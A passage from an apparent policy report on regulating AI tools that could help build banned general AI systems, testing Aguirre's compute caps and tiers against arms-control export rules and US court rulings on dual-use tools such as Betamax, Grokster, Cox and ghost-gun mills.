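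Aguirre applies a different principle to failed experiments. When developers train several models and discard many of them "on the basis of human judgment", the discarded ones do not count toward the one they keep. A human choice is enough to exclude them, even if no one changes the input. Suppose a laboratory trains twelve candidates with 10^26 FLOP each and keeps the one with the best test score. If a program picks that model, all twelve affected the outcome and the total is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over the cap. The total is only 10^26 FLOP if a researcher picks the same model from the same scores. Casper and colleagues object to leaving out discarded branches because developers could hide much of their work in them.

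A great deal of computation could fall under this exemption. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computation for research and development. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, generated data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the share of FLOP outside the final runs is probably somewhat smaller than the share of spending. Not all of that computation would qualify as discarded trials for one particular model, either. But a laboratory that let an AI tool choose its experiments would see its totals rise sharply under Aguirre's rule, and could lower them again by having a person click to approve the tool's choices.

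Significantly editing generated data by hand is close to impossible. A model needs roughly two operations per weight to produce one token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. With 10^25 FLOP, a writing tool with a trillion weights can produce about five trillion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 125,000 years just to read them. In practice the company would edit with software. If the software is an AI system, its computation is added to the graph. If a person writes a simple program that deletes every second document, the dataset changes enormously, but the tool still wrote everything that remains.

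A workable definition would therefore have to depend on what survives of the tool's output. As long as the tool's text or code still largely determines what the new model learns, the tool's computation should count, no matter who approved the output. A regulator could check this by training one small model on the raw data and another on the edited data. If the two are equally capable, the editing was not significant. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, so the burden of proof would have to stay with the developer, where Aguirre's conservative assumption already puts it.

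Even this definition does not cover ideas. An optimiser may find an algorithm that a researcher can describe in a paragraph. If the researcher understands it and writes a new version for the training program, only the idea survives from the tool's output, and the human contribution is plainly significant. The European Commission similarly excludes computation that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans" and gives research into more efficient training as an example. Casper and colleagues call basic research of this kind a grey area and rely on itemised reports that auditors can check. The exclusion is hard to avoid, because otherwise every model's total would include the computation behind everything its designers had ever learned from a computer. But it also means that a compute multiplier, perhaps the most valuable thing a permitted tool can supply, is the easiest to get past a human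 cut-off.

### A chip that everyone uses

Suppose an AI tool arranges the circuits of a new chip, and most of the industry buys the chip. Whether the tool belongs in the graph of a model trained on that chip depends on how one reads "could potentially change". If the phrase covers only changes to the results of the chip's calculations, the developer has a clear reason to leave the tool out, because a different layout would have carried out the same multiplications at a different speed, with the same results. If it also covers changes to which model the company trains, the tool belongs in the graph, because without the faster chip the company might have trained a smaller model, which would have given different answers.

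The second reading leads to absurd results. If the design tool contained a general model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, every network trained on the chip would start with that total, even a hospital's program for sorting X-rays, so none could use the safe harbour for small systems. Adding the same amount to every total also wouldn't help distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones.

Regulators would probably exempt inputs that are equally available to everyone, much as Casper and colleagues exempt free resources. That would be sensible for counting, but it would exempt chip-design tools entirely. A laboratory that designed a chip for its own use would have a weaker claim to the exemption, though it could still argue that the layout changed only the speed.

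### Narrow tools joined by a script

A company might also buy four narrow tools, each in the second-lowest tier. The first proposes changes to a network's architecture, the second writes fast kernels, the third filters data and the fourth predicts which experiments will succeed. An engineer writes a short script that runs all night, passing each tool's results to the next. No single tool has the triad, but together they can carry out a research programme without supervision.

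Aguirre provides for combinations in one place. His limit on running speed applies to an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software", and the graph adds up all the networks behind an output. But four narrow tools would fall well below both limits, so the tiers matter more. The script makes the combination autonomous, and the combination may match experts at each task. It is not obviously general, since its tasks are fixed and all concern AI. If it isn't general, it would belong in RT-2, where a developer has to register before training. But the engineer trained nothing, and the toolmakers finished their training long ago and may not know that the script exists, so no one has a duty to register when the dangerous combination appears. Only the safety case before deployment could still catch it.

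Aguirre recommends building "composite systems" from AI components and ordinary software as a safer alternative to AGI. No component would come close to AGI, and people could follow what passed between the components. Only the whole system would be both general and highly capable, and it would be under strict human control. The engineer's script has the same architecture but lacks that control. A list of components would look the same in both cases, so a regulator would have to examine the assembled system while it ran and find out where a person could intervene.

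The problem extends beyond AI research. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is AGI on its own. Software around a model can also make it much more capable without further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which made Anthropic's base model much better at programming by connecting it to tools. A rule that classifies each model when its developer releases it would miss both. Aguirre's test for autonomy partly covers the gap because it includes systems that someone can "easily" make autonomous, but his tests for generality and intelligence have no such clause.

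### Rules that depend on use

The "risk and use" clause in RT-1 gives a regulator one way to consider what a narrow tool is for. Aguirre writes in a note that especially risky uses should get more scrutiny. He says, for example, that an AI system with expert knowledge of virology should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

The same reasoning applies to tools for AI research. The virology system does no harm on its own, but its answers could help someone make a weapon. Likewise, a narrow optimiser's algorithms could help someone build a prohibited system. If a regulator moved the optimiser up one tier, its developer would need a safety case and independent audits before release. However, Aguirre doesn't name AI research as a risky use or say whether "major harm" in a safety case includes harm done later by a different system. Unless that is settled, the developer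 could write a safety case that covers only the harm the optimiser does directly.

These duties also begin at deployment, and the most important tools may never leave the laboratory that made them. Aguirre does not explain whether using a tool in-house counts as deployment. EU law offers a partial precedent. According to the European Commission, a company places a general-purpose model on the market even if it uses the model only internally, as long as the internal process is essential to a product or service for others. A coding model that helps a company build its next commercial model might meet that condition. The rule would not cover a narrow optimiser, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

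Aguirre's note against systems "that can autonomously self-improve" is stricter. It would also forbid self-replicating systems, systems designed to escape enclosure and deliberately deceptive AI. A program that rewrites its own code and installs the result without human approval would clearly be illegal. The note would not cover most permitted tools, either because a person installs the improvements they propose or because they improve a different model, which the Sanders bill's self-modification trait doesn't cover either. Read literally, it would also not cover two systems that took turns improving each other, though a court might well treat them as one.

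### Would liability deter a toolmaker?

Aguirre's scheme imposes strict liability on those who create or host a triad system, but not on its end users. The liability is also joint and several, so any responsible firm may have to pay for all the harm. He considers this important for AI because so many firms contribute to one product. A company whose coding assistant wrote the training program might be one of them, but the proposal doesn't settle whether supplying a tool amounts to helping create the system.

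If it does, toolmakers could owe large sums. Suppose a toolmaker sees a 1% chance that a customer's system will cause $10 billion of damage. If every firm paid only for its own contribution and the toolmaker's was 5%, its expected cost would be $5 million. If the customer went bankrupt and the toolmaker had to pay everything, the expected cost would be $100 million. A toolmaker facing the larger cost has good reason to find out who its customers are. It may also find the risk impossible to price, because it sells to thousands of firms and never sees what they build. It would probably demand that customers promise to cover any claims, but a bankrupt customer couldn't keep that promise.

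The safe harbours may remove the risk altogether, since narrow and passive tools qualify for ordinary, fault-based liability. If that protection extends to harm done by a customer's system, the rule would reward toolmakers for not asking about their customers' projects, because one who never asked would have a good defence, while one who ignored clear signs of an illegal project might lose in court. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the safe harbour to harm that the tool does directly, but this would expose makers of ordinary software to claims over systems they had never heard of.

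This uncertainty matters less for the leading AI companies, which build many of their own tools. A company that uses its own coding model to create a triad system is liable as the system's creator, whether or not the ban covers the model. It is unclear whether independent suppliers, such as a firm that sells chip-design software, are liable.

Liability applies after the harm, and a company can lose no more than it owns. Aguirre accepts that liability "is not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks and relies on regulation for those. In his liability scheme, only a judge's power to halt a dangerous project could work earlier. That power covers "AI training and inference activities", and running a permitted tool is inference. A judge could therefore stop a laboratory from using a legal optimiser, if someone outside the laboratory knew about the project and could prove what it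 was for.

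## How do arms-control rules treat equipment for making weapons?

Arms-control law has dealt with permitted tools for more than fifty years. A lathe can cut parts for a tractor or for a machine that enriches uranium, and the same steel vessel can hold pesticide or nerve agent. Such goods are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate uses and uses in making something prohibited. Treaties and export laws use four tests to decide which of them to control, often several at once:

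- Special design: somebody made or adapted the item for the sensitive purpose.
- Listed performance: the item reaches a figure on an official list, such as a cutting accuracy.
- Known end use: the supplier knows, or an official has warned it, that the buyer wants the item for a weapon.
- Purpose: whoever holds the item intends it for a prohibited activity, whatever the item is.

### Why the nuclear suppliers needed a second list

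The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, regulates equipment according to what it was designed for. Article III.2, as published on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* page, covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce plutonium and enriched uranium. Members may supply these to a country without nuclear weapons, but only under safeguards, which are inspections and accounting run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

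The treaty names no particular equipment, so exporting countries had to draw up their own lists. They first formed the Zangger Committee, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints the committee's own history in its *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Both groups keep a "trigger list", so called because selling anything on it triggers safeguards. The suppliers' rules, published in the IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2007), also control a buyer's resale of the equipment to any country.

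Special design works well as a test for items with only one use. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin tube that has hardly any other use. But the steel in the tube and the machine that shapes it are ordinary industrial goods, and they were not on the trigger list.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Much of its effort had gone into buying uncontrolled dual-use items and using them to build restricted "trigger-list" items, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* The suppliers held no meetings between 1978 and 1991, although Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods.

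In Warsaw on 3 April 1992, 27 countries adopted a separate arrangement for dual-use exports, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) called the most important export-control initiative of recent years. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* puts the first list at some 65 items. Suppliers chose goods that could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to fuel production outside safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Material, and Related Technology*. Many entries are defined by measured performance. One covers milling machines that can coordinate movement along or around five or more axes at once, whatever their designer intended. Exporting a listed machine requires a licence, but a car factory can still buy such a machine.

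The list later grew to cover software, including programs that let a controller coordinate five axes, but it still bound only the countries that had adopted it. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a smuggling network that used a workshop in Malaysia, which was not in the group, to make centrifuge parts for Libya. Western governments exposed the workshop only after they intercepted a shipment in 2003.

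### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a list, because ordinary industry uses so many poisons. Article II treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. For example, a dye works may keep tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is one step away from mustard gas, but the same drums are chemical weapons if the owner intends to make mustard gas. The condition about quantities gives inspectors something to measure, since a small dye works with enough thiodiglycol for the whole country would have to explain why it needs so much.

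The convention also lists chemicals in "schedules", which determine what members must declare and open to inspection, not what counts as a weapon. A new poison is therefore illegal as a weapon even if no schedule lists it. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. No schedule covered that family of chemicals, but the convention already banned its use as a weapon. Members added it to the schedules the following year.

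Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but it kept chlorine, which every country needs for clean water. The convention's inspectorate later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on a hospital. The criterion made the attack plainly illegal, but nobody could have told beforehand which cylinders were for bombs.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar criterion for germs and toxins but no inspection body. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and then ran a huge weapons programme, partly inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, until Russia admitted it in 1992. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and outsiders had no right to enter and check how it was being used.

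Both treaties also cover people who help with prohibited activities. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to assist, encourage or induce "anyone", "in any way", to do what the treaty prohibits. Members must also pass criminal laws that apply the same prohibitions to people on their territory. The ban on assistance could cover supplying a pump, a loan or advice, even if the item isn't specially designed for weapons or named on a control list. The treaty doesn't specify how much the helper must know. Domestic courts settle that question with tests such as primary purpose and inducement.

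The Chemical Weapons Convention divides equipment in factories that once made chemical weapons into two classes. "Standard" equipment is what the chemical industry generally uses, such as fire extinguishers. "Specialised" equipment includes machines for filling munitions, any reactor in the main production line, and anything specially built or installed for weapons work, such as vessels of high-nickel alloy that an ordinary plant would not need. An ordinary reactor therefore counts as specialised if it was used in that line, even if the manufacturer sold identical ones to paint companies. A government that wants to convert such a factory to peaceful production has to destroy its specialised equipment.

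### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the submarine propellers

During the Cold War, Western countries and Japan coordinated their limits on sales to communist states through CoCom, a committee in Paris. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no binding treaty and no penalties for members. CoCom's secret dual-use list covered goods designed or mainly used for making arms, goods containing unique know-how useful for making them, and goods that filled a gap communist countries were unlikely to fill themselves.

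CoCom allowed computer-controlled machine tools to be sold to the Soviet Union only if they could coordinate no more than two axes. Shaping a large, smooth propeller requires more axes, and smooth propellers make submarines harder to hear. In April 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB ordered four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. The Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The companies told their governments that these were two-axis machines for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). In 1983 Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines.

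The false papers worked because nobody compared them with the goods. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a Norwegian study of the affair, explains that neither country's customs service could check the shipments physically. On paper, Kongsberg sold a two-axis controller made specially for trade with Eastern Europe, but it delivered a version that could handle all nine axes. Whether the equipment met the limit therefore depended partly on a computer and its software, which an official can't judge from the size of the crate. Accounts conflict on how the sale came to light. Japanese officials said that Hitori Kumagai, an employee of a trading firm that had helped to arrange it, wrote to CoCom after trying to get money for his silence in December 1985. According to Wrubel, Pentagon officials credited a series of clues. The public heard about the sale in April 1987.

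An inquiry commissioned by Toshiba found that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly approved the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more. A court fined the company only two million yen and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Bown (2023) recounts that the affair broke in the United States amid anger over the trade deficit with Japan. Congressional negotiators agreed to shut Toshiba Machine out of the American market for three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan said it believed that U.S. proposals* (1988). Japan raised the maximum prison term for such exports from three to five years and planned to more than double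 its staff of export inspectors.

It is unclear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* cites a secret American assessment, which estimated that the Soviets gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that countering this would cost the United States $25–30 billion. But the same article reports that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, and Kumagai said the machines were not fully tested until autumn 1984. The newest attack submarines were already in the water by then. Two of the four nine-axis machines went to a shipyard that built only surface ships, although Kumagai believed the other two went to a nearby submarine yard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company's lawyers said its staff had seen similar French machines while installing Toshiba's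 in 1983.

The timing makes the largest claims hard to believe. The naval analyst Norman Polmar was more cautious in the Monitor article. He thought the machines had probably done nothing for the latest submarines, but would let the Soviets make good propellers faster and more cheaply over the years. Most tools help in this way, which makes the damage from any one sale hard to prove. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems between 1974 and 1987, but Wicken judges that most of them, which had three axes, hardly improved Soviet production.

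### Catch-all controls and end-user undertakings

Buyers can always look for items that are not on the control list. After Iraq, governments responded with catch-all controls, which require a licence for any item, even an unlisted one, when the supplier knows or is told that it is meant for a weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its dual-use guidelines in 2004. In the European Union, an exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. US officials can also require a licence for a certain product or customer by sending the company a letter, without issuing a new regulation.

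US export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. This partly solves the problem of toolmakers that avoid asking about their customers' projects, but a seller with no particular reason to be suspicious still doesn't have "knowledge" under the rules.

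Suppliers learn about end use largely from buyers. In an end-user undertaking, the buyer states in writing what the item is for and promises not to divert or resell it. CoCom had exporters collect such declarations, and the nuclear dual-use guidelines require an assurance that covers the item "or any replica thereof". Toshiba Machine's paperwork shows that an undertaking offers little protection if nobody checks it. But it does give prosecutors a clear lie to charge and makes a seller's later claim of ignorance less convincing.

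Wrubel lists four questions that the US Department of Defense asked about a possible dual-use sale: whether the item suits the buyer's stated civilian use, whether there is evidence that the buyer does military work, how hard the item would be to divert, and whether the buyer could divert it unnoticed. A buyer's promise not to divert the item is most useful when diversion is hard and visible, because the buyer can't easily break it.

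### Chipmaking equipment and rented chips

The controls closest to AI cover the machines that make its chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Exporters needed a licence for machines whose performance met listed thresholds. A catch-all extended this requirement to other American goods if the exporter knew they were going to a Chinese factory making chips above a certain standard. The rule also covered labour, since American citizens and residents needed a licence to help such a factory.

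The United States does not make all the important chipmaking machines, so it needed help from its allies. Japan and the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, introduced their own controls in 2023. In October of that year, the United States closed loopholes in its first rules, which limited China's ability to buy and manufacture high-end chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. By then the Chinese company SMIC had already made an advanced phone chip for Huawei by using older ASML machines more intensively than their designers had planned. As with the propellers, a determined buyer could get further with weaker tools than the list implied, though at a higher cost.

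In 2026 the United States loosened some controls and tightened others. Samsung and SK hynix, South Korean memory makers with factories in China, lost a standing exemption and now need annual licences for chipmaking tools, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a company blog post. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming it would deny licences to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China and began to judge each application separately, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Applicants must explain how the buyer will prevent forbidden users from accessing the chips remotely and must list certain remote customers, including those in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced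 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that on 31 May the bureau confirmed that its chip controls also cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

A Chinese company could still rent chips in a third country. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop this. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

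"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the threshold. If they ran for a year at 40% of their top speed for ordinary training, they would perform just under 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of Aguirre's training cap. The threshold applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between them.

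The rule also covers changes of use, so a data centre that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents them to a large Chinese developer. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, are exempt because the bureau sees no comparable threat in them. The rule thus combines listed performance, known end use and purpose.

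The rule covers a service, but only through the hardware. The licence requirement applies to the export or transfer of a chip, and renting out the chip's computing power is the forbidden use. A data centre built entirely without American technology would therefore not be covered. Still, the rule shows that a government can restrict what a supplier does for a customer even when the customer never takes possession of anything, which is how most people use advanced AI tools.

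### Applying the tests to AI tools

Suppose a law bans building any system with the triad, and a legislature also wants to control the tools that help build one. Three examples cover much of the range of such tools: a passive code-writing model, a chip-layout optimiser and a search tool for more efficient training methods.

| Test | Code-writing model | Chip-layout optimiser | Training-recipe search tool |
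|---|---|---|---|
| Special design | Misses it, unless somebody adapts it for a banned project | Reaches it only if the rule names chip-design software | Reaches it if the rule covers tools for training any AI |
| Listed performance | Reaches it only with a threshold that also covers ordinary programming assistants | Workable, using the type of chip it can design | Hard to apply, because its value is unknown until it finds something |
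| Known end use | Reaches a sale or service to a customer with a known banned project | The same | The same, but a laboratory may have built the tool itself |
| Purpose | Reaches any use meant to build a banned system | The same | The same |

Like a lathe in a weapons factory, a code-writing model in an AI laboratory is a general-purpose tool. US export law's definition of "specially designed" generally excludes software developed for general use, and a model that writes tax programs and games would probably qualify for that exclusion. If a laboratory trained the model further on its own private training code, one could argue that the model had been "prepared" for AI research. But the laboratory could get much of the same help by pasting that code into the unmodified model, so the test would restrict a step the laboratory doesn't need to take.

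Export controls already apply the "specially designed" test to chip-design software. In August 2022 the United States required a licence to export programs specially designed for developing chips with a new transistor type, including programs that turn a circuit description into a finished layout. The optimiser would fall under such a rule if it handled those chips. The rule is easy to describe because it depends on what the software designs. In May 2025 the government went further and sent letters telling the main suppliers that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China, then dropped the demand in July. A government can evidently restrict such software very quickly. But these rules only separate advanced chips from simple ones, so they would not distinguish chips for a prohibited system from equally advanced chips for weather forecasting.

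The training-recipe tool most resembles the centrifuge tube, since nobody would use it except to train neural networks. But most networks are harmless, and the tool could equally improve a hospital's X-ray program. A narrower rule could cover only features that are useful in very large training runs, such as methods for spreading the work over tens of thousands of chips. Few hospitals need those, just as few paint factories need high-nickel alloy. But it would miss a tool that searches with small models and finds improvements that also work on large ones.

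The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied a listed performance threshold to AI models, controlling the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes. A compute threshold like this would miss a small optimiser that finds a large compute multiplier. A list based on benchmark scores would catch the best coding models, along with software that millions of ordinary programmers use, and would need constant revision as models improved.

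A rule based on known end use avoids these problems because it doesn't need to describe the tool. A toolmaker that learned of a customer's illegal project would have to stop serving that customer, whether the tool was a coding model or a data-cleaning program. The Pentagon's four questions point to a weakness in this rule: AI tools are easy to divert, and whether the provider can notice depends on what it can see. A two-storey milling machine is hard to move secretly, but a customer who uses a coding subscription to write billing software can use it to write a training program just by typing a different request.

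Export rules also apply only when there is a transfer or a service to somebody else. When a laboratory makes its own tools, there is no supplier whose knowledge could be tested. Purpose is the only one of the four tests that clearly covers a company using its own tool. A developer's plans, budgets and messages could show that it intended to build a banned system. It could also help to check whether the "types and quantities" are consistent with the stated purpose, since a company that says it is making an X-ray program has little reason to run ten thousand experiments on models with a trillion weights.

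But an intention to build something prohibited is harder to identify in AI than in chemistry. Someone who makes sarin knows what it is, while a laboratory may not know whether a model will reach expert level across a broad range of tasks until it has trained and tested it. A compute cap makes the forbidden act clearer, since a company either plans to exceed 10^27 FLOP or doesn't. But a laboratory that uses a search tool to get dangerous capabilities out of a smaller run intends to obey the cap, and so has no prohibited purpose. To cover compute multipliers, a purpose test would have to refer to the capability that the cap is supposed to prevent.

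### Where the analogy fails

The maker of a machine tool keeps some influence over it after the sale. Toshiba Machine's contract included five years of service and spare parts, and its engineers and Kongsberg's travelled to Leningrad to get the machines running. When Norway found out, it could still cut off support for equipment Kongsberg had already delivered. Someone who has downloaded an AI model needs no spare parts and can make a thousand copies in an afternoon. The promise about "any replica" of a nuclear item was written for buyers who would need years to copy a machine, whereas one leak of model weights can supply everybody. US export law also generally does not control published software, so a company that releases a model openly needs no licence, whoever downloads it.

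A tool that customers use over the internet is easier to control than one they download, because the provider keeps the weights and can close an account. For hosted tools, the remote-access rule is a better precedent than the milling machines. Controlling access helps only while hosted tools are clearly better than downloadable ones. CoCom's members faced the same question about goods that the Soviet Union could buy elsewhere. The United States allowed exceptions for such goods, since a ban would have cost its own companies sales without denying the Soviets much.

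Restricting general coding models would also burden legitimate users more than restricting nine-axis machine tools did. Few factories outside shipbuilding and aerospace needed to coordinate nine axes, so CoCom could restrict such machines without affecting ordinary industry much. A general coding model has no similar specification that separates prohibited uses from ordinary ones, because the abilities that help a laboratory write a training program also make the model useful to everyone else. A rule strict enough to deny the model to the laboratory would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with AI research.

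The largest difference between these controls and a ban on triad systems is whom they restrict. The nuclear lists, CoCom and the chip controls keep equipment from outsiders while members go on using it. In 1987, for example, no one suggested that American shipyards should scrap their own milling machines. A ban on triad systems would apply first to the companies and countries that lead in AI. They already have the tools, so controls at the border would do almost nothing to stop them.

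The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better model in this respect, because it bans the weapon for all members and applies the purpose test within each member's borders. Members with stockpiles had to destroy them, and the United States finished in 2023. But most governments saw little military value in poison gas by the time they signed. The companies that would have to obey a ban on AGI still want to build it, and in the meantime they can use each tool for many lawful purposes.

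## How does domestic law treat tools for making illegal things?

Domestic legislatures and courts regularly deal with tools that help people break the law, such as copying devices, milling machines and pill presses. US law has the most developed tests for such cases. Depending on the statute, a court may consider what the maker designed the tool to do, how the seller advertised it, what the supplier knew about the buyer, or whether the seller kept records and reported the sale.

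### From video recorders to internet access

In the 1970s Sony began selling the Betamax, a home video recorder. Universal and Disney sued because customers were copying their programmes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods with plenty of lawful uses, and held that the maker of a copying device is not liable for its customers' copying if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because its owners mostly recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use, and because some broadcasters did not object to the copying.

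The test is generous because a product only has to be capable of lawful use. Two file-sharing companies, Grokster and StreamCast, relied on it twenty years later. They gave away software that let people swap files directly, and a study for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available were copyrighted. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), all nine justices ruled against the companies because of their intentions. Under the ruling, a company is liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" (quoted in the Supreme Court's statement of the question in a later case, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, 2025). Grokster and StreamCast had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that had lost in court, and their advertising income rose with use. They had also made no effort to filter out copyrighted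 files, though the Court said in *Grokster* that this would not be enough by itself. Grokster shut down and agreed to pay $50 million.

In the later case, the company knew which of its customers were accused of breaking the law. Cox, an internet provider, had received over 160,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies sued it for continuing to serve repeat offenders, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but still held Cox liable.

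On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Seven justices held that a provider is liable only if it encourages infringement through specific acts or offers a service tailored to it, meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that "mere knowledge" of what a customer will do is not enough. Cox had warned and suspended subscribers and closed some accounts. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard that made a supplier liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other grounds for holding suppliers liable, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony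 Music* (2026).

### Tools for breaking digital locks

Congress set a stricter rule for devices that defeat copy protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans selling or supplying a device that meets any of three conditions: its maker designed it primarily to get around the protection, it has only limited commercial use beyond that, or the seller markets it for that purpose.

321 Studios sold a program that copied DVDs, and argued that customers could lawfully use it to make backups. The same argument had succeeded for the Betamax, but in 2004 a federal court in California ruled against the company. The program had to break a disc's encryption to copy it, and the statute forbids supplying a tool that does this, whatever the copy is for.

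Germany applied a similar test to hacking software and reached a result closer to *Sony*. Since 2007 its criminal code has banned making or supplying programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Security professionals use many of the same programs to test their clients' defences, and some challenged the ban in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court rejected their complaints in 2009 because the ban didn't apply to such programs. It covers a program that is suitable for crime only if the developer meant it for crime and showed that intention outwardly. Britain's Computer Misuse Act goes further, because it also punishes anyone who supplies an article, even an ordinary tool, "believing that it is likely to be used" for such a crime.

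### Gun kits and the machines that make guns

American gun law distinguishes an unfinished gun from a tool for making one. Federal law requires gun dealers to have a licence, check buyers' backgrounds and sell guns with serial numbers. Kits of unfinished parts let buyers avoid these requirements. In 2022 the federal firearms agency extended the rules to some kits, and seven Supreme Court justices upheld its regulation in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The statute covers any weapon that is designed to fire a projectile or "may readily be converted" to do so. Justice Gorsuch wrote that an ordinary person with ordinary tools can finish the frame in some kits "in minutes", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of 'ghost guns'* (2025). Kits that need special tools or further expertise may fall outside the rule, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi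 v. VanDerStok*.

The ruling would help a regulator with a prohibited AI system that is nearly finished, such as a capable general model that becomes an agent after an afternoon of programming. The Sanders bill's summary has a similar clause about systems that people can "easily" modify. But a coding assistant is more like the drill that a buyer uses to finish the kit, which the ruling doesn't cover.

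California's *Penal Code section 29185* bans the sale of any computer-controlled milling machine or 3D printer whose "sole or primary function" is making firearms, except to a state-licensed manufacturer. It also bars unlicensed people from owning one. When California passed this law in 2022, the Texas company Defense Distributed was selling a mill called the Ghost Gunner. A nearly identical machine called the Coast Runner later came on the market, and California sued over it.

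In its defence, Coast Runner (2025) called the machine a "generalized multi-purpose" mill with no primary function. The company's lawyer told the court that the machine could also make screws. Judge Loren Freestone found that the companies had probably tried to evade the law by "essentially rebranding" the Ghost Gunner, according to Courthouse News' *Texas ghost-gun machine maker must stop selling to Californians, judge says* (2025). In April 2025 he barred them from selling or advertising the machine in California while the case continued. The new manual still contained the initials "GG". A notice on the company's website had told Californians who ordered a Ghost Gunner that they would receive a Coast Runner, according to *People of the State of California v. Coast Runner Industries, Inc* by Giffords, a gun-control group that represents the state in the case.

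The ruling is only preliminary, but it shows that a design test for a machine with many uses needs evidence of the machine's history and marketing, which here revealed its purpose better than its specifications did. A manufacturer with no such history, selling an identical mill to jewellers, would have had a much stronger defence.

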